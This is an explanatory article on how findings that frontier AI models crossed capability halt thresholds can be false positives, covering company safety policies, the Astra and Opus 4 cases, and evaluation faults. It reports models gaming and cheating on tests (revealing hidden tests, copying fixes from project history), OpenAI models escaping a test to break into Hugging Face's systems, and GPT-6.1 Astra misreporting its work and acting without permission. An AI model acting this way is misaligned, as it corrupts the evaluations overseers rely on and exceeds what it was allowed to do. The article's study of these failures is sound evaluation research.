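# Correcting false-positive findings that an AI model crossed a halt threshold

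## Capability thresholds, halts and the findings that trigger them

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems or helping someone to make a biological weapon. Several of these companies have published safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must take stronger measures. A halt threshold is a capability threshold at which the developer must stop training, testing or releasing the model. A finding is a formal judgement, made by a developer or a public authority, on whether a particular model has reached a halt threshold.

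Findings rest on test scores, expert opinion and assumptions about what an attacker could do with the model, and any of these can be misleading. A false positive is a finding that a model crossed a threshold when it had not. If work on the model stops as a result, that is a wrongful halt. The developer loses money and time, and people who would have put the model to good use can't use it. The opposite mistake is a wrongful resumption, which means ending a halt when the model had in fact crossed the threshold. Trying to correct a false positive risks a wrongful resumption, because the people reviewing the finding may also be wrong.

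### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's capability thresholds, how it tests for them and what happens when a model reaches one. It covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each field has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. A model at High would make existing dangers considerably worse, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at Critical would create an unprecedented kind of danger, so safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

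A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools to find and build zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no help from a person. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owners have taken extra care to protect it.) The second is to invent new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

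OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no list of the systems that count as hardened or critical, so two competent examiners could look at the same successful attacks and disagree about whether the model had met the condition. Whether a human intervened is easier to check, though even this depends on how much help the testers built into the tools beforehand.

A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst known agents, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. It reaches Critical in AI research if it can fully automate that research. One sign of this would be that it produces a generational improvement in AI models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

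In all three fields, a finding of Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards and security controls would be adequate at that level. The halt is therefore conditional, and a finding of Critical need not keep a model from release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached Critical in cyberattack and that OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test those safeguards. The definition of Critical may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023.

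### From test scores to a finding

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test is a proxy for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides in advance which score on it would indicate that the model may have crossed the threshold. For example, the questions on biological weapons follow the process from the first idea to the weapon's release, and some deal with troubleshooting laboratory work.

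Staff report the scores, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. In a deeper study, specialists may try to get harmful help from the model, scientists may run laboratory studies, or an outside organisation may carry out its own assessment. A high score alone therefore does not establish a finding. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, including evidence about the quality of the tests. The group then advises the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated. That person makes the final decision and may also act without the group, although a committee of the board of directors can review the decision and the board itself can reverse it.

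Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of in a test, using prompts, tools, extra training and more computing power. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, at the highest settings it has, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The harness, which OpenAI calls the "scaffold", is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during the test, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness.

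A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, or when the model can access them during the test. OpenAI worried about contamination when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. The company then made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser.

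Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the means they already have. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on uplift, specifically whether the model gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. A model could answer every question in a biology test correctly and still provide little uplift if a novice could have found the same answers elsewhere or would fail at the laboratory work anyway.

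OpenAI says it aims for tests with both high precision (the share of positive results that are right) and high recall (the share of real crossings that the tests catch). When evidence is thin, a developer can usually raise one only by lowering the other, and OpenAI leans towards recall. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody may later build a better harness. Where a model may be sandbagging, i.e. performing differently in a test than it would in real use, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or else assume a conservative upper bound. Leaning towards recall seems right for harms that nobody can undo, but it means that some positive findings will be wrong.

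### Who can make a finding

Developers mostly judge their own models under rules that they wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to have a firm halt threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to stop training a model that reached a specified level unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and, Semafor reported, replaced the all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's chief executive has since called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argued for a slower pace and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

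Some critics think that companies should not be the judges. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that the public cannot assume developers will do the right thing on their own, and he called for meaningful oversight. He is worried about developers that do too little. The incentive is different with false positives, because a positive finding delays a product. This gives the developer a strong reason to check it for mistakes, and much less reason to check a negative finding. A correction that comes from the developer alone will therefore draw some suspicion even when it is right.

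Without a law that specifically allows it to block unsafe AI models, a government that wants to stop one has to use broader powers, chiefly its control over exports and over what companies may sell on its market. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei has proposed such a law for the United States, under which government-approved testing and outside audits could block an unsafe model. In the European Union, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk. This gives the developer further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but does not in itself halt the model.

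Company rules and public law also overlap. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks and said that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

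No international body appears to have the power to declare that a model has crossed a halt threshold. The evidence is indirect: at the end of November 2026, the politicians and companies that wanted common limits were still proposing them. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree an accord on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The plan, called the Manchester Compact, includes evaluation of models by independent experts and some assurance that humans can intervene when a system strays from its goals. It is not binding, as Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* pointed out, and Britain intends to agree limits on acceptable risk, not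 to stop development.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might have.

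OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a yardstick alongside other evaluations. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. If an international body ever based a finding on such a number, both the developer contesting it and anyone defending it would have trouble showing whether the number was correct.

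### Why a halt ends

A halt that rests on a finding may end for one of four reasons:

- The finding was wrong. The model never had the ability in question, and whoever imposed the halt lifts it on learning this.
- Somebody repaired the danger, which was OpenAI's purpose when, as A News reported, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work.
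- The threshold changed, or the consequence that the policy attached to it, while the model stayed as it was.
- The parties struck a bargain. A government might, for instance, let a model back on the market in return for a promise from the developer, with neither side conceding anything about what the model can do.

A correction is needed only when a finding is wrong. After a repair, the finding still stands because the model has the dangerous ability, and resumption is safe for as long as the repair holds. If the finding is corrected instead, there is no such ability to guard against, at least in the field concerned, but the tests need to be checked because the same fault may have led to wrong findings about other models.

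Changing the rule also leaves the finding in place. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer. If a halt ended on this ground, there would be no new evidence about what OpenAI's own model can do, because the decision would rest on the other developer's conduct.

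Repair is the only one of these endings that OpenAI included in its instruction to halt. The halt lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For a mistaken finding, the framework has at most general provisions. OpenAI has committed to reassessing its evaluations as elicitation techniques develop, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework has no set procedure for withdrawing a finding or standard for how strong the contrary evidence must be.

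It may be hard to tell a correction from a changed rule or a bargain, and the people involved may prefer it that way. A developer under commercial pressure would rather say its tests were wrong than admit it relaxed its policy, and an authority that made concessions in a negotiation has a similar reason to say it has new evidence. Outsiders can ask to see that evidence, and if nobody produces any, a relaxed rule or a bargain is the more likely explanation.

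## When a finding counts as a false positive

Halting after a finding makes sense only if the model can do what the test measures, people could cause serious harm with that ability, and the threshold is set near the point where the harm begins. People who call a finding "wrong" often don't say which of these they dispute, although each mistake needs a different correction.

### Measurement, inference and threshold errors

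A finding is a measurement error when the model never had the ability that its score seemed to show. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report, describes a case that involved contamination. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier model, o3, had scored 43% on it with web access, just above the median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates. After OpenAI removed more of the contamination, o3 fell below that median. The correction is to repeat the test without the fault for every model that took the faulty version.

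In an inference error, the score is accurate but the ability it measures doesn't lead to the feared harm. Regulators made this kind of error when they listed saccharin as a suspected carcinogen because it gave rats tumours, which formed by a process that humans don't share. The error is especially likely in biology, because most of the tests are on a screen and making a weapon requires laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach top scores on the published tests, which leave out so much of real laboratory work that it is hard to know what the scores imply.

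Leading AI models already outperformed experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models also help novices in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

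The trial's result counts against inferring a large uplift from a high test score, but a modest uplift remains quite possible. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

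Repeating the written test would not reveal an inference error, because the model would get the same score again. Correcting the error requires evidence about people using the model in realistic conditions, which is scarce. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported a trial of this kind on biological weapons. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon, so even that trial measured planning rather than laboratory skill.

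A threshold error is a fault in the policy. The model has the ability and people could use it as the policy describes, but no serious danger begins at that point. Suppose a policy halted any model that could find an unknown flaw in widely used software, even one that only makes a program crash. Many findings would be true, but many of the halts would be pointless. These findings would not strictly be false positives, since the models did cross the threshold as written. The remedy is to amend the threshold for every model, because reviewers who called such findings false would be rewriting the policy one model at a time.

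The wording of a threshold determines whether a given mistake is an inference error or a threshold error. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education, so a trial with such people could show that a finding was false. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity depends instead on what the model can do to software. If a Critical model did little damage because defenders repaired flaws quickly, the finding would still be correct and the error would be in the threshold. In a dispute over a halt, such as the one over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it helps to establish early which error critics are alleging.

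The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's threshold definitions had become more specific by August 2026. One newer threshold, as summarised by hugobowne in *CB Threat Models*, covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", a condition missing from the 2025 definition. The same model could therefore be over the old threshold and under the new one. The change alone doesn't show that the old threshold was in the wrong place, because Anthropic may only have wanted to make it clearer.

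### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

A precautionary finding treats a model as over a threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out. This is a claim about the evidence, so it can be correct even if the model later proves weaker than feared. For example, a developer might take precautions whenever it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed. If it makes this finding for ten models, each at exactly 10%, on average nine of them will not have crossed. The findings for those nine were not mistakes, provided that 10% was a fair reading of the evidence.

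Anthropic built this reasoning into its policy, explaining in May 2025 that its stronger protections applied both to models that had reached a threshold and to models it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one. A model just under the threshold could therefore still need the protections. To show that the company was wrong to apply them, a critic would have to show that the evidence available at the time already put the model well below the threshold.

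Whether withdrawing such a finding corrects an error is debatable. One can argue that it is only an update, because nobody said anything false. A doctor who isolates a patient until a test result arrives has not made a wrong diagnosis if the result is negative. Also, if developers had to admit to an error every time a precaution turned out to be unnecessary, they would have a reason to wait for firmer proof, which is dangerous when the possible harm is a biological weapon.

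A halt does the same harm whether the finding behind it is definite or precautionary. If the model had not crossed the threshold, the halt was wrongful in its effect, even if the decision was reasonable. A claim that no later result can count against is also unsatisfactory, because a developer could say "we cannot rule out a crossing" about every new model and never have to ask whether its tests were any good.

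The public may not notice the difference between finding a capability and being unable to rule it out. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an Infosecurity Magazine article began by reporting that the company had assessed the model's cyber capabilities as "critical", and gave the more cautious wording two paragraphs later. Readers who remember only the opening would take a later withdrawal as an admission that OpenAI had been wrong.

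Whether a precautionary finding counts as a false positive should depend on why the developer doubted that the model was below the threshold. If the developer read its evidence fairly and better evidence arrived later, withdrawing the finding is an update. If the doubt came from a contaminated test or a misread result, the finding was unsound from the start, and withdrawing it corrects an error even though the developer never claimed that the model had crossed. A series of precautionary findings can also reveal a faulty method when a single one would tell us little. For example, if a developer estimated a 50% chance of a crossing for each of ten unrelated models and none had crossed, either its method was faulty or there was a coincidence with odds of about one in a thousand.

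### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's doubt about whether Astra had reached Critical lasted less than a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It described the tests as preliminary but paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

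Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Much of the work on the model remained paused, and the company now monitored every use of Astra with tools. Part of the slowdown had another cause. That summer, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to secure its research systems. It would have had a reason to do so even if new tests had cleared Astra in August.

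On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. On OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a web browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

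The attacks exploited previously unknown flaws, so contamination is unlikely to have caused a measurement error. How OpenAI applied its threshold is more open to dispute. The announcement describes one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, but the threshold requires "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also summarised the finding as an ability to work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than working without human intervention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding when the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

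Later tests therefore supported the precaution, at least in OpenAI's own judgement. But the August decision was sound because the evidence at the time left the question open, and it would have been just as sound if the later tests had not supported it.

### ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4

Two precautions from 2025 did not reach such a clear end. Neither was a halt, because both companies released their models with stronger safeguards.

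Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters against weapons-related answers and security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic said that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested before. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 was better than previous models at advising novices on biological weapons. These reports are evidence that the model had improved, but not that it had crossed the threshold.

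Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might return to the lower level of protection if it did not. It had also decided before the launch to use the stronger protections on its next flagship model, partly to gain practice with them. That reason would have applied even if Opus 4 had turned out to be well below the threshold.

Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) that it was still substantially uncertain whether some of its models had definitively passed their thresholds. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and the company said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.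 The trial by Hong and colleagues included models from the Opus 4 series, but participants could switch freely between companies' models, so its main result cannot show whether the risk from any one model was low or high.

By then, the practical question was about newer models. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, and hugobowne reports that the company later considered another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to have "likely crossed" the newer chemical and biological threshold. We can't tell from a finding about a later, stronger model whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold in 2025.

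OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025 was similar. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and that a series of improvements could take a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. This is a good reason not to approve every small step automatically. It is a weaker reason to think that this step crossed the threshold, and it doesn't show that the earlier models were safely below it.

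The test results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.
- Seven outside experts thought it could help people with laboratory experience considerably, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

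ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, read the same report and concluded that the agent performed similarly to past models such as o3. One member of OpenAI's staff, whose public defence of the decision Fortune (2025) quoted, wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company could not be sure of the danger.

Some people described the decision in firmer terms than the report did. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called the agent the first model that the company had "classified" as High for biological risk. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, used the same verb and praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The language around Opus 4 caused similar confusion. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety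 Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the grounds for lifting them differ. A definite finding has to be shown to be false, while a precaution ends once the developer can rule out the danger.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI again treated its reasoning model as High in biology and again said it lacked definitive evidence. It had extended the precaution to a new model without confirming the finding for the old one. It is unclear whether any developer has formally withdrawn a finding. Developers have little commercial reason to spend months clearing an old model when its successor needs the same safeguards anyway. A halt would give them a reason, because they could not use or sell the model until somebody settled the question.

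### GPT-6.1 Astra and faults of behaviour

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model behaved, not because of a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*).

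Jain's objections were about what GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do when a user gave it a task, not the most it could do, so new evidence that the model was worse at cyberattack than OpenAI had believed would not have answered them. OpenAI could also have been wrong about the model's behaviour, for instance if its tests had counted harmless shortcuts as deception, but it would have needed different tests to find that out. The *Journal* also reported, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base model. If that training makes the new models honest and willing to ask permission, OpenAI will have fixed the fault, but its reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra will still have been correct.

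## How an evaluation can overstate what a model can do

A false positive usually starts with a test score that is too high or an accurate score that people read too much into. These faults arise in testing and are separate from misleading company announcements. Many of the best-measured examples come from tests of programming and puzzle-solving, but the same faults can affect the tests developers use to decide whether a model has crossed a halt threshold.

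### Cheating

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR reports its results as a "50% time horizon", the length of task it expects a model to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

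GPT-5.6 Sol often looked for a way around the task. Sometimes it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its grade, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

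| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheats as successes treats copying an answer the same as working one out, a mistake that an evaluator who never looked for cheating would make unknowingly. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, any value above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks anyway.

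METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level in AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a reasonable workaround, but it made an outside judgement depend partly on the developer's own numbers.

Other audits suggest that cheating is common in programming tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at five sets of tasks. AI judges counted a success as cheating only if the record showed that the model had deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand, and the judges matched them in all 31 cases where the two agreed.

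One of the five sets was SWE-bench Pro, in which a model has to change real software so that it passes hidden tests. On 49 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Fable 5 had both passed, Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% and Fable 5 on 73%. In a similar comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 68% of the tasks. The models usually cheated by searching the project's stored history, which contained the human programmers' solution. The rate then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better behavior, because they had not ensured that every model had the same access to the project history and the internet.

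Blocking a model's access to existing fixes shows how much of its score came from looking them up. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Scores dropped sharply after Jain's company, Cursor, sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

Tests are hard to repair fully. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, a repair blocked access to the project history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere on the machine, and the model found it in one of seven new attempts. Evaluators who rerun a repaired test therefore also need to check how the model passed. Tests can have many other flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular tests of AI agents and found 219.

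Models also cheat on tests of dangerous abilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that some models looked up walkthroughs for its cyberattack challenges. Others crashed a server with a generic attack when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. Passing this way is weak evidence of the skill that CAISI was testing, but it doesn't prove that the model is harmless. Crashing a server is itself an attack, and a model that finds hidden files has shown some ability to get past barriers. A reviewer who discounts the cheated passes should check whether the cheating is evidence of another dangerous ability.

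### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination can also happen during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for this in an older test of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, all three could recall the original fix or the exact wording of the task.

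GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions never clearly specified. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

The same audit found many faults that made models look worse than they were. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the instructions did not mention. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether faulty tests had lowered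 it more than remembered answers had raised it.

OpenAI found so many faults of the second kind partly because it looked only at problems that a model often failed. Tests that let wrong answers through would mostly be among the problems that models pass.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro found some faults that could let incomplete work pass and others that could reject correct solutions. The best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while a separate review by software engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The AI-assisted review found tests weak enough to pass incomplete work in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%. Most of the other faults caused correct solutions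 to fail.

OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the older test. Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI says that results like these inform its safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework. A developer that wants a finding withdrawn has to do more than show that a test was faulty, because if most of the faults made the model fail, correcting them would raise its score and strengthen the finding.

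### Harness effects

The choice of harness can greatly change the same model's score on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

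The two figures measure different things, so neither is simply the false one. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. The higher figure would usually be more relevant to a halt threshold, since an attacker with access to the model could use those features too.

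The overstatement came from comparing scores across harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but a policy that judged models by their improvement over their predecessors would have recorded a much bigger jump than the evidence supported. Evaluators can also err by not testing weaker models at all, an issue in the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5.

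### Errors in the analysis

Even when every task is sound, a mistake in the statistics can raise the result. METR (2026) described one in March that had inflated its time horizons for the strongest models. METR estimates the chance *p* that a model completes a task with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's successes and failures.

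Until 3 March, METR's software also penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, this raised the time horizon. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. If *β* is 1, its time horizon is 9 hours. If *β* is 0.8, the flatter curve reaches 50% later, and the time horizon is almost 16 hours. Many very long tasks would have corrected the error, because the model's failures on them would have shown where the curve falls, but METR had none longer than 30 hours. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

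The March post also tried other defensible analysis choices, and most of them lowered the results for recent models too. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of just under 12 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, this fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, although METR saw no sign that the model had memorised them. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though this change improved the model's record, because removing its few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

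The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had used estimates for the rest. The longest estimates are probably too long. When METR tried to correct for this, it estimated that the time horizons of leading models might be about 30% too high, but it could not rule out any error between zero and 60%.

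Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. But a halt threshold is a fixed number, and two sound analyses can put a model on opposite sides of it. If a policy stopped work on any model with a time horizon of at least ten hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would be over the threshold with all the tasks included and under it without the public ones.

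### Test scores and laboratory work

A genuine score can also overstate how much practical help a model gives. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests this, because novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, registered their main measure of success in advance, and kept the staff who assessed the results from knowing who had used AI. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, without a protocol to follow.

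Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, far more than did. Records of what participants typed suggest why AI helped less than expected. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two in five never showed the AI a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching. Biology tests use questions that experts write in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask.

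The trial does not show that any threshold finding was false. The interval around its estimate of uplift includes both moderate hindrance and considerable help. Anthropic's 2025 threshold gave no number for "significantly assist", so people could disagree about whether even the top of that range would count.

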